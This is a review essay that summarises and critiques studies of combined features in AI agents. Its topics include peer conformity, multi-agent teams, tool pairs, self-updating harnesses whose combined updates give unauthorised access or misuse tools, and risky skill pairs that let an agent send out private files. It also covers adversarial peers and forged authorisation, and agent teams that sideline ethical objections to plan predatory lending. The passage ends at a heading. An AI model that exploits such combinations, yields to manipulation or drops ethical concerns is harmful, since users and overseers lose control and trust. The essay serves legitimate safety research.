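Joint loss here means that each tool saves money alone, but using both costs more than using the cheaper one alone. The clearest case is Sonnet 3.7's first pass over all the problems, where each tool alone cut the cost by about 2 per cent but the two together raised it by 52 per cent. The 2 per cent savings are small enough to be chance, so each tool alone may have made no real difference to the cost.

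In the other three comparisons over all the problems, using the board alone raised costs, so a developer who tested it that way would have rejected it.

Reed and colleagues also measured turns, time and the share of problems solved. The next table shows how many of the four comparisons (two models and two passes) had a joint loss on each measure.

| Measure | All problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
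| Cost | 1 | 3 |
| Turns | 0 | 2 |
| Time | 1 | 4 |
| Problems solved | 2 | Not reported |

The agent solved slightly fewer problems with both tools than with one or neither. In Sonnet 3.7's first pass, it succeeded in 101 of 102 attempts with neither tool, all 102 with either tool alone and 100 with both. In Sonnet 4's second pass, it succeeded in 100 with neither, 101 with either alone and 97 with both.

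The benefit of each tool alone on the hard problems is probably exaggerated. Reed and colleagues selected problems on which the agent without tools had been expensive, and some of those runs were expensive by bad luck. New runs would tend to cost less even if the tools did nothing. This bias doesn't affect the comparison between one tool and both, but each hard-problem average comes from only 11 to 17 runs.

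The most consistent result is the overhead. Across all the problems, the pair had the highest cost, the most turns and the longest time for both models in both passes. Agents wrote 1,142 journal entries but read only 122, so much of the extra work was writing.

Even this pattern may not be stable. Reed and colleagues repeated the experiment a month later, after changes to Anthropic's service. For Sonnet 4 on hard problems, the pair went from 5 per cent more expensive than no tools to 20 per cent cheaper, and became the best setup. Reed and colleagues still describe their findings as robust.

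### Notes from another team

Whether an earlier team's notes help may depend on what the next team would do without them. In *When Context Hurts*, Vigraham (2026) gave teams of five Claude Sonnet 4 agents ten software design tasks and measured how many of the known design choices they discussed. Some teams also received material from a previous team.

For a rate limiter, which restricts how often a user can send requests, teams without notes discussed only 3 per cent of the choices because they went straight to the standard solution. Giving teams a transcript of an earlier team's discussion raised this to 59 per cent. For a program that manages other software on a cluster of computers, the transcript lowered the share discussed from 48 to 26 per cent.

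Vigraham concludes that notes help teams that would otherwise explore little and hurt those that already explore a lot, citing a correlation of −0.82. The correlation depends heavily on one task, the rate limiter. For transcripts, the published scores give −0.83 over all ten tasks but only −0.29 without that task. An irrelevant document also raised the rate limiter teams' coverage to 39 per cent, which means that much of the benefit on that task didn't come from the notes' content. The harm is better supported, since transcripts significantly lowered coverage on five of the other nine tasks.

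### Equal reasoning budgets

A team of agents often does more reasoning than a single agent, which can make teamwork look better than it is. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave teams and single agents the same limit on reasoning tokens. They tested four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on MuSiQue and FRAMES, two benchmarks of questions that require combining several facts.

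In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps that agents carry out in turn. In the roles team, agents work in parallel as solvers, a fact-finder and a sceptic. In the debate, agents answer and then criticise each other. In the ensemble, a judge picks the best of several separate answers. The table shows average accuracy across all models and both benchmarks.

| Token limit | Single agent | Sequential | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
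|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela set aside the results at 100 tokens because the models produced no useful reasoning at that limit. The single agent has the highest average at every other limit, but three of the teams score almost as high at 10,000 tokens. Another design, which solves parts of the question in parallel, reached only 39.9 per cent. Teams sometimes beat the single agent in individual tests. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0 per cent and the single agent 41.9.

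The systems had the same limits but didn't always use the same amount. At a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as much visible reasoning in the sequential team as it did as a single agent. The team still did worse on MuSiQue. It correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent got wrong, while the single agent correctly answered 124 that the team got wrong. In 23 of those 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

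Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M the messages that a team produces from C. Processing the context can't add information about the answer, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. An ideal reader of the full context could always write the messages itself and then answer from them, so it can't do worse than an ideal reader of the messages alone.

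Real models don't make perfect use of their context, and may find a good summary easier to use than the full text. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the context given to Qwen3-30B. With 30 per cent of the tokens masked or replaced by random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70 per cent the sequential team did better. Adding irrelevant sentences never put the team ahead.

The argument also assumes that the team has no information that the single agent lacks. Tools can break this assumption, and Tran and Kiela didn't test any. Three agents searching different company filings may find facts that a single agent never reaches, as probably happened on Finance Agent. The theory therefore doesn't contradict the gains that Kim and colleagues found.

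### Models trained to work in teams

Most of these experiments used models that had little or no training in teamwork. The computer scientist Diyi Yang reports in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that leading coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared the work. Teams may also act less ethically than a single agent or fail to follow their best member, according to research described in Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026).

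Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for exchanging messages. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. This suggests that some of the losses in older experiments occurred because the models had not been trained to work together, rather than because of teamwork itself.

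Larger teams still bring diminishing returns. Claude Opus 5.5 gained most when Anthropic went from one agent to ten. Within two hours, a team of 100 did much better than teams of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that the useful work of a team of n GPT-5.6 Sol agents grows roughly as n to the power of 0.5 to 0.7, so ten agents would do about three to five times the work of one.

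In September 2026, however, researchers at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley found that teams beat single agents on certain benchmarks even when the single agents had ample time and resources. Understanding AI reports that only a team completed one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress.

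## Pressure from other agents' answers, with and without reasoning

Agents in a team usually read one another's answers, and one agent's wrong answer can lead another to abandon a right one. For example, a model that correctly answers 66 to the baker problem when working alone may switch to 60 after reading that seven other participants answered 60. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) defines conformity as a model giving up an answer it gets right alone and adopting its peers' wrong answer. Switching to a different wrong answer doesn't count.

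A joint loss requires two features that each help alone. An experiment in which the peers are always wrong can't produce one, because their answers are harmful by design. It can still show whether reasoning makes the harm larger or smaller, but this comparison requires four scores: with and without reasoning, each with and without the peers' answers.

### Seven scripted peers

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The multiple-choice questions came from nine tasks, which covered science knowledge, logical deduction and a text version of comparing line lengths. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, the researchers gave it the question again in a fresh context, along with answers from seven peers who all chose the same wrong option, such as "Participant 1: C". The researchers had written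 these answers in advance rather than collecting them from real agents.

Without reasoning, the models conformed in 13.3 per cent of trials on average. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, conformed in 40.8 per cent, and no other model exceeded 16.9 per cent. Excluding Llama-3.2-3B lowers the average to about 10.8 per cent.

Soffer and colleagues compare this with a rate of 32 per cent in people, which the psychologist Solomon Asch reported in 1951. Asch placed one participant among actors who all named the wrong line when asked to match lengths. The comparison is loose, since people can easily see which lines match, and most of the models' questions were of a different kind. On the text version of the line task, five of the 12 models exceeded 32 per cent, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

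An instruction to explain the reasoning before answering halved the models' average rate, from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent (p = 0.002).

### Allies and group labels

In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer reduced conformity from 32 to 5.5 per cent. One ally made no significant difference to the models' average conformity rate, which went from 13.3 to 14.1 per cent without reasoning and from 6.7 to 6.0 per cent with it, though the four largest models conformed slightly less with an ally. The two smallest conformed in 25.2 per cent of trials with two allies, but in only 3.5 per cent with four, when the allies outnumbered the peers who gave the wrong answer. These small models seem to have followed the more common answer.

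Soffer and colleagues also told the models which group each participant belonged to. The groups were arbitrary colours, humans and AI systems, or model families. The table gives conformity rates averaged over these three kinds of label.

| Who gives the wrong answer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Peers without labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
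| Own group, with a correct ally from the other group | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Other group, with a correct ally from the model's own group | 5.2% | 3.9% |

Without reasoning, a correct answer from an outsider made the models more likely to follow their own group's wrong answer. Even meaningless labels had an effect. A model assigned to "Group Blue" conformed to a wrong Group Green majority in only 4.2 per cent of trials. However, the models followed human majorities about as often as they followed peers without labels.

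Reasoning reduced the effect of the majority's identity from 9.1 points to 2.4, but Soffer and colleagues' direct comparison of the two groups still shows a significant difference (p = 0.001). They nevertheless conclude that identity stops mattering once the models reason, because neither 8.1 nor 5.6 per cent differs significantly from 6.7.

### Does reasoning protect a model?

This experiment comes closest, of those discussed here, to measuring how reasoning and peer pressure interact, because the models answered alone and under pressure, both with and without reasoning. Only questions that a model solved alone count, so its score without peers is 100 per cent either way. If only switches to the peers' answer count as errors, peer pressure lowered the score by 6.7 points with reasoning and 13.3 points without it. The interaction contrast is therefore −6.7 − (−13.3) = +6.6 points, which means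 that reasoning reduced the damage. However, the models solved more questions alone with reasoning than without it, so the two rates may cover different questions. The majority was also always wrong, so a model that ignored its peers completely would get a perfect score.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested peers who were right as well as peers who were wrong. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered a question, saw six peers' answers and answered again. When all the peers were wrong, the models gave up 63.9 per cent of their right answers without step-by-step reasoning and 36.5 per cent with it. But reasoning also made the models less likely to accept a correction when all the peers were right.

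Qu and colleagues suggest that the model's first chain of thought, which stays in the context window, supports its first answer whether or not that answer is right. Selection may also contribute, because the questions a model still gets wrong after reasoning are probably harder. The experiment compares unanimous peers with a group of three right and three wrong peers, so it measures how reasoning interacts with unanimity, not with the presence of peers.

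In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) ran a larger test with 23 open models released between 2023 and 2026. They used questions from MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), GPQA (harder science questions) and SimpleQA (short facts such as names and dates). When four peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models adopted it in place of a right one in 22.8 per cent of cases on MMLU, 54.8 per cent on GPQA and 71.0 per cent on SimpleQA.

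Some of these right answers were lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn. When Hussain and Nielbo counted only answers that a model had already kept despite one wrong peer, the MMLU rate fell to 14.7 per cent. The MMLU rate also varied across models, from 1.8 to 83.7 per cent. More accurate models conformed less, but size made no difference.

Hussain and Nielbo scored each remedy on two measures. Resistance is the share of right answers that a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are right. Instructions that required an immediate answer improved one measure but worsened the other. For example, a prompt to reflect raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3.

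Reasoning improved both measures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only on MMLU subjects whose answers the models could work out. On GPQA and SimpleQA, reasoning also improved one measure at the expense of the other. This makes sense because a model can check a sum by redoing it, but more reasoning won't produce a date that wasn't learned in training.

The experiment has no condition with reasoning and no peers, however, so even the improvement in both measures doesn't show a positive interaction. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong when it answers immediately. Correct peers alone would fix 60 of these mistakes, reasoning alone would fix 20, and both together fix 70. Receptivity has risen from 60 to 70 per cent, but the interaction contrast is

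70 − 60 − 20 + 0 = −10

because some of the mistakes that the peers correct are ones the model would have fixed by reasoning. This would be redundancy.

### Reasoning as an excuse

There is much less evidence that reasoning helps a model justify giving in. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Qwen2.5-14B read a text that contained the right answer but sided with three wrong peers. When asked to explain, it cited the majority of the responses. This is a single chosen example, and the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Conversely, Soffer and colleagues note that chains of thought often leave out the cues that changed an answer, so a chain that never mentions the peers doesn't prove that the model ignored them.

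A model can also give in to a majority without losing the knowledge behind its original answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined facts that require two steps, like the questions in HotpotQA, and found that models that gave in still represented their original premise. The models included Qwen3.6-27B and answered in at most 12 tokens, which left little room for written reasoning.

Peers' wrong answers can also make reasoning models less accurate. Ko and colleagues tested o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, alongside five peers instructed to argue for a wrong answer. The questions came from BBQ, a benchmark about social stereotypes. Some BBQ questions don't contain enough information, so the right answer is "unknown". On such questions about gender, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 97.5 per cent with honest peers to 21.5 per cent. The accuracy of GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, fell from 97.4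 to 16.7 per cent. When the text did contain the answer, accuracy fell to 58.2 per cent for o4-mini and 38.8 per cent for GPT-4o. This suggests that reasoning offers some protection when the text provides evidence, but comparing two different models can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Overall, reasoning seems to protect models on questions they can solve, but much less on the rest. Most of the reasoning experiments used small or older models, so their rates are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. But *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested also conformed when the suggested answer was close to the model's own. Distant answers had almost no effect, and ten peers were often no more persuasive than five.

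### Corrections and new mistakes

Whether a model benefits from reading its peers' answers depends on how often they are right. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, studied this with KAIROS, a benchmark that simulates a quiz contest. The model sees earlier rounds in which each peer often or rarely agreed with it, and then the peers' answers to a new question. The researchers tested five Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. If p is the share of questions that a model gets right alone, R the share of right answers it keeps and U the share of mistakes it corrects, the change in accuracy is

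(1 − p) × U − p × (1 − R)

Song and colleagues found that the models generally lost more right answers than they gained. The benchmark makes this likely. Each peer either supports the model's answer or opposes it in one of two ways. Both kinds of opposition push the model towards a wrong answer when it is right, but only one offers the right answer when it is wrong.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B with peers who had always agreed with it in earlier rounds.

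| Peers' behaviour | Right answers kept | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Support the model's answer | 99.2% | 2.9% |
| Oppose with a plausible wrong answer | 54.0% | 13.9% |
| Oppose with an implausible wrong answer, or with the right answer if the model is wrong | 51.2% | 72.5% |

If the three behaviours are equally common, the model keeps 68.1 per cent of its right answers and corrects 29.8 per cent of its mistakes. At these rates, its accuracy stays the same if it gets about 48 per cent of questions right on its own, and falls if it starts higher. If its peers always offered the right answer when it was wrong, it would correct nearly three quarters of its mistakes.

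KAIROS compares accuracy with and without peers but doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The best version after training scored 65.6 per cent alone and 60.7 per cent with peers, but the researchers had both changed its training and told it to reason.

Peers in a real debate give reasons and can change their minds. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), Wynn, Satija and Hadfield had groups of three agents answer separately, then read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over two rounds. The table gives majority-vote accuracy before and after debate for five of the ten groups. CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

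| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral-7B | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each model | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Debate lowered the scores of all ten groups on CommonsenseQA and seven on MMLU, but raised the scores of six on GSM8K. Many of the changes are within the margin of error. The mixed group gained 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.4 on GSM8K, so weaker agents can learn from a stronger one. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored higher than this group, with 82.6 per cent on MMLU and 93.2 per cent on GSM8K.

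Agents changed a right answer to a wrong one most often when neither of the other agents agreed with them, and less often as agreement grew. Wynn and colleagues take this as a sign of social influence, but a right answer that no other agent shares is also more likely to be a lucky guess on a hard question, and the other agents' arguments may have been persuasive. Promising the agents a reward for correct answers did not reliably prevent these changes. The agents wrote out their reasoning throughout, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning made them more or less open to influence.

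### Peers and the choice of tools

The experiment by Ko and colleagues also included decisions about tools. One agent read the answers of five peers, each with a one-sentence reason, and then made the final decision. Some peers tried to answer correctly, while others had instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer. On the MetaTool benchmark, the agent had to decide whether a request needed a tool, or which of ten tools suited it. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions when Qwen2.5-14B played every role.

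| Decision | Alone | Five honest peers | One adversary | Two adversaries | Three adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a tool needed? | 55.6 | 56.8 | 56.0 | 40.9 | 8.8 |
| Which tool? | 69.2 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 68.2 | 58.7 |

The score of 8.8 per cent is far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The honest peers probably helped lower it, since they ran on the same model and often made the same mistakes. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a mistaken honest peer gives the same answer as the three adversaries, whereas honest mistakes in choosing among ten tools can be spread over nine wrong options.

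The prompt also told the agent to decide "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain itself. The agent was therefore partly following an instruction when it adopted its peers' answers, so the results may overstate how much peers would influence it under a neutral prompt.

Honest peers often helped. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy on difficult science and mathematics questions from 46.8 to 53.8 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy in judging whether a tool was needed from 70.4 to 75.2 per cent. Tools can also make a group more reliable. In *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026), agents played a detective game, and some had a tool that tracked what they could infer. When only a minority had the tool, the group's accusations were almost as accurate as when every agent had it. Some of this gain may come from the tool users' own accusations,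 which were almost always right.

A search found no experiment that varies tools, reasoning mode and social context together. The study by Ko and colleagues involves all three but doesn't vary them in combination. Its agents chose tools but never ran them, and its only reasoning model, o4-mini, answered only the BBQ questions. Ko and colleagues also didn't test o4-mini without peers, so its results can't show an interaction between reasoning and pressure.

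*The Troy Moment* (2026) varied the tools available to Fable, Gemini and Sol models and what they learned about other agents' behaviour when a task was impossible. Fable did not treat the other agents' example as permission, and Sol largely ignored it. Changing the tools made little difference to how the models interpreted the example. It mattered most when Sol received a forged authorisation, which is a claim to authority rather than a peer's answer. It is unknown whether, for example, a calculator would make a reasoning model less likely to copy a wrong sum from its peers.

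## Parts that are safe alone and unsafe together

Combining features can also make a system unsafe, even when it still completes its tasks. Zhang and colleagues open *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* with an agent that lets anyone in an authorised group use the bank accounts stored in its memory. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a new bank account to the memory. Neither update alone lets Bob use the new account, because he must be in the group and the account must be in memory. Together they give him access, although nobody decided that he should have it.

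Zhang and colleagues study harnesses that rewrite their own instructions, memory, skills and tools as they gain experience. Zhang and colleagues use the term "compositional safety failure" for unsafe behaviour that appears only when several updates, each safe alone, are active together. The updates may come at different times, and each would pass a safety check when it arrived. Alice's call screening and Bob's call forwarding failed in the same way, because each worked correctly until both were in use.

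The bank account is an illustration and not one of their results, which come from running a language model.

### The four-way panel

Each test gives the agent the same request four times: with the original harness, with update A, with update B, and with both. Zhang and colleagues call this an interaction panel. The four scores are again f(0), f(A), f(B) and f(AB), but here they measure safety.

A panel is eligible only if the original harness is safe, and each update alone is also safe and still lets the agent do its task. An eligible panel counts as a failure if the agent breaks a safety rule only when both updates are active. It must also be clear from the record of the run, including its tool calls and their effects, that the combination caused the violation.

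If a safe run scores 1 and an unsafe one scores 0, every failure has the scores 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the interaction contrast is

0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1

The updates don't have to make the agent safer, so this fits the wider definition of interference and not strict joint loss.

Zhang and colleagues used three safety benchmarks: the banking part of AgentDojo; tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, which covers many kinds of tools and risks; and Agent Security Bench, which has ten specialised agents in fields such as finance, law and medicine. They also tested updates in threes, but only if the original harness, each update alone and each pair of updates were all safe and useful.

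| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Unsafe pairs | Eligible triples | Unsafe triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 of 600 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 of 540 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 of 182 | 2 (18.2%) | 9 of 637 | Not evaluated |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 of 1,362 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 of 681 | 3 (0.5%) |

A developer who tested every update alone and every pair of updates would have approved all 18 unsafe triples. The rate for Agent-SafetyBench is very uncertain, because two failures in 11 panels are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 52 per cent.

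### How the researchers built the cases

These rates don't show how common such failures are in real products, and Zhang and colleagues don't present them that way. For AgentDojo, they wrote 60 variants of one request, which asks the agent to calculate a refund. They had one memory update, nine prompt updates and one tool update, and paired the tool update with each of the others:

60 × (1 + 9) × 1 = 600 panels

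All 22 failures therefore involve the same tool and the same kind of task. Another tool might have produced far more failures or none. Every AgentDojo triple likewise contains the same memory and tool updates, and only the prompt update and the request vary.

For Agent Security Bench, the researchers gave each of the ten agents one extra tool that could do something consequential. They removed four tasks whose wording might have authorised the tool's use, leaving 47. The tools come from the benchmark's own attack scenarios, and one is named "InvestmentDiversionTool", but the agents never saw the attackers' instructions. Nobody wrote a malicious update. However, because the researchers chose tools that would be dangerous in the wrong situation, the test is a sensible way to find failures but gives a poor estimate of how often they occur.

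Every agent ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, so the results can't show whether a leading model of late 2026 would make the same mistakes.

A more basic problem is that Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the failures could be due to chance. Suppose the updates on Agent Security Bench don't interact, but the agent misuses the new tool in 1.5 per cent of the runs where it is available. The eligibility rule discards panels in which the agent misuses the tool with that update alone. Of the 1,243 that remain, about 19 would still fail with both updates active, which is the number observed. Inspecting the record of each run helps explain what the agent did, but doesn't show how often it would do it again.

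For chance alone to explain the reported failures on AgentDojo, about 14 per cent of runs would have to be unsafe, which is less plausible but not impossible. In 443 of the 600 panels, at least one of the three simpler versions was unsafe or failed at the task, so problems were common even without the combination. One way to test the chance explanation would be to count the panels with the opposite pattern, in which the tool was unsafe alone but safe with the other update. If chance explained all the reported failures, the two patterns should be about equally common.

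Zhang and colleagues also built a monitor that checks risky combinations just before the agent acts, and it stopped 40 of the 43 unsafe pairs.

### Skills that pass inspection one at a time

Users create their own combinations when they install skills. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) uses the term "skill composition risk" for skills that seem safe alone but cause harm in a shared system. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often the conditions for this arise. Suppose one skill can read files but has no access to the internet, while another can send data over the internet but can't read files. An agent with both could send out a private file.

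Wang and colleagues collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and had a program list what each could do. They defined ten forbidden combinations of abilities, such as reading files together with sending data. Individually, 651 skills contained no forbidden combination. These form 211,575 pairs, and the program flagged 22.25 per cent of the pairs as containing one.

People checked a sample of 200 flags with the help of two language models, and the results imply that only 18.2 per cent of all flags pointed to a real risk (95 per cent interval 11.3 to 27.4). Multiplying this by the percentage of pairs that were flagged gives an estimate that about 4 per cent of all pairs, or roughly 8,600, carry a real risk. The estimate assumes that real risks are spread evenly over the flagged pairs, some of which have several flags.

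A risky pair of skills does no harm until a model uses it. Wang and colleagues therefore asked three Claude models, in plain words, to download a program and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to do so in all 39 trials and requested both steps in 36 of them. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. When only the installed skills were changed, compliance was highest with no skills installed, at 17 of 18 trials, probably because the agent's ordinary command line was enough. The outcome in this test depended on the model's willingness to obey rather than on the pair of skills.

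Combinations of skills can still be harmful. *CoSA* (2026) tested combinations that researchers had selected as dangerous. These led to violations in 41 of 60 requests, compared with 5 of 60 for single skills. The agents completed 55 tasks in both conditions.

### Safety measures that weaken each other

Features meant only to make a model safer can also interfere with each other. A company might first train its model to refuse harmful requests and later have to make it forget someone's personal data. Both steps change the same parameters, so the second may partly undo the first. *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this interference using six defenses: two against harmful answers, two against leaks of private data and two against stereotypes.

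Let M0 be the original model, M1 the model after one measure, and M2 the model after a further measure. S is the risk that the earlier measure was supposed to reduce, with higher numbers meaning more risk. The Relative Regression Rate is

[S(M2) − S(M1)] / [S(M0) − S(M1)]

The rate is the fraction of the earlier measure's improvement that the later measure reversed. A rate of 0 means none of the improvement was lost, and a rate of 1 means the risk returned to its original level. A negative rate means the later measure reduced the risk further.

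In one case, Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B to prefer safe answers, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). They then applied NPO, a method for making a model forget particular data. After DPO, the model gave harmful answers to 46.7 per cent of a set of dangerous prompts, a risk of 0.467. After NPO, the risk was 0.5095. The reported rate is 0.228, which implies an original risk of about 0.653:

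(0.5095 − 0.467) / (0.653 − 0.467) ≈ 0.228

NPO reversed 23 per cent of the safety improvement from DPO, leaving the finished model less safe than the model with DPO alone but still safer than the original. The increase amounts to about 17 of the 404 prompts.

### Fifty-seven conflicts

Meng and colleagues tested ordered pairs of the six measures on six models. Each measure can come before four others that target a different risk, which makes 24 pairs per model and 144 tests in total. They counted a conflict when the later measure reduced the risk it targets but the risk targeted by the earlier measure rose. This happened in 57 of the 144 tests.

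Any rise in the earlier risk counts as a conflict, however small. In 19 of the 57 conflicts, the later measure undid less than 5 per cent of the earlier improvement. In ten it undid more than half, and the most any measure undid was 79.8 per cent. In 81 other cases the earlier risk fell further. If later measures pushed the earlier risk up or down at random, about half of all cases would show a rise. The 57 conflicts are fewer than that, so they are no evidence that safety measures generally conflict.

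Meng and colleagues trained each pair only once, and they warn that the counts describe these training runs, not how often the same pairs would conflict if trained again. They generated three sets of answers to the dangerous prompts, which reduces noise from sampling but not from training.

CAT is a safety measure that trains a model to resist deliberately distorted inputs. Applying it after a measure against stereotypes made the model's preference for stereotypes grow again, undoing 19 to 72 per cent of the earlier improvement. This happened in all 12 cases, across six models and two measures against stereotypes, which is too consistent to dismiss as chance.

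The evidence that the order of measures matters is not clear-cut. In Llama-3.2-1B, applying the privacy measure RMU after DPO undid 31 per cent of DPO's improvement in safety. Applying DPO after RMU lowered the privacy risk slightly further, with a rate of −0.058. Meng and colleagues conclude that the order matters, but the rate always describes the risk that the earlier measure targets, so the first result is about safety and the second is about privacy. Comparing harmful answers from the two finished models would show the effect of order directly.

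The rate also uses only three of the four scores: those of the original model, the model with DPO and the model with both measures. It leaves out the model with NPO alone. If NPO makes any model less safe, the worked example resembles the outdated notes, which did the same damage with or without the search tool. The researchers must already have trained a model with NPO alone, because NPO comes first in other pairs.

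### Side effects of a single measure

*One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, October 2025), an earlier study from the same group, examined how a single safety measure affects risks it doesn't target. NPO alone made Llama-3.2-1B comply with harmful instructions 35.2 per cent more often than it originally did. Some of the damage in the worked example may therefore be unrelated to DPO.

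However, in *Defenses at Odds*, NPO lowered the same model's share of harmful answers from 0.295 to 0.259 when applied after CAT. This suggests that NPO's effect depends on which defense was applied before it, although single training runs aren't conclusive.

The 2025 study covered 32 models, 14 of which other researchers had released as improved versions of existing models. Of 166 comparisons, 128 (77.1 per cent) showed a significant change in an untargeted risk, with 83 increases and 45 decreases. Chance alone would produce about eight significant results.

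Meng and colleagues compared five runs of each original model with five runs of its safer version, using the same random seeds for both. This gives stronger evidence than checking whether the result rose or fell in a single comparison. But each set of five runs used the same trained model, so a significant result doesn't show that training the model again would have the same side effect.

They tested whether any further training would do the same damage by training the original models on GSM8K arithmetic, with similar settings, in four cases where a safety measure had raised a risk it did not target. The arithmetic training lowered the risk in two cases and raised it in the other two, by 10.1 and 19.9 per cent. In those last two cases, the safety measures had raised it by 35.7 and 56.3 per cent. Most of the harm in these four cases seems to come from the safety measures themselves.

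Some tests can also miss a side effect that others detect. After one safety measure, a Mistral model answered direct requests for private information no more often than before, but it leaked 60.1 per cent more email addresses when the researchers used prompts designed to extract them.

A developer can find side effects of this kind by testing each measure against every important risk. To find conflicts between measures, the developer needs to test again after each later change. Both studies used models with at most 13 billion parameters, so their numbers provide little evidence about the much larger models that leading companies now release.

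### Teams that find more profitable and less ethical solutions

The parts can also be whole agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared single agents with teams running on the same model. Ten of the 12 tasks were consulting projects, and the other two were software tasks. In the consulting projects, agents with roles such as research director or cost analyst exchanged emails and produced a proposal. The researchers based these projects on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies.

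In a summary on Anthropic's blog, Shen and colleagues describe a project in which a regional bank wants to earn more from consumer loans, and the most profitable are high-rate loans to people with poor credit. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target these customers because it considered this predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. A team of Opus 4.1 agents planned to find customers in low-income areas and offer them loans with automatic refinancing. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

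A language model scored the ethics of the consulting proposals against Anthropic's published principles for Claude. An agent that refuses the job gets a perfect score, so refusals could have explained the gap between single agents and teams. Excluding them narrowed the gap only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original scale of 1 to 7, a reduction of about 22 per cent. Human raters also judged 74 proposals without knowing their origin. They gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, a somewhat smaller gap than the model's scores of 0.85 and 0.42.

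Records of the discussions suggest two causes. Dividing the work gave many agents a narrow job, such as financial projections, in which the ethical question never came up. Agents that did raise concerns sometimes got no reply, and their colleagues left them out of later emails. In the software tasks, reviewers ran the existing tests and approved the work without considering the wider goal. In the news recommendation task, single agents usually added fixed rules to filter out misinformation, while teams almost always left the choice to a language model.

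The single agent received a list of the team's roles and had to simulate their discussion, so role-play alone is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the results don't show that teams behave worse on ordinary work. A client who looked only at the business score would have preferred the team.

### A newer model in the same teams

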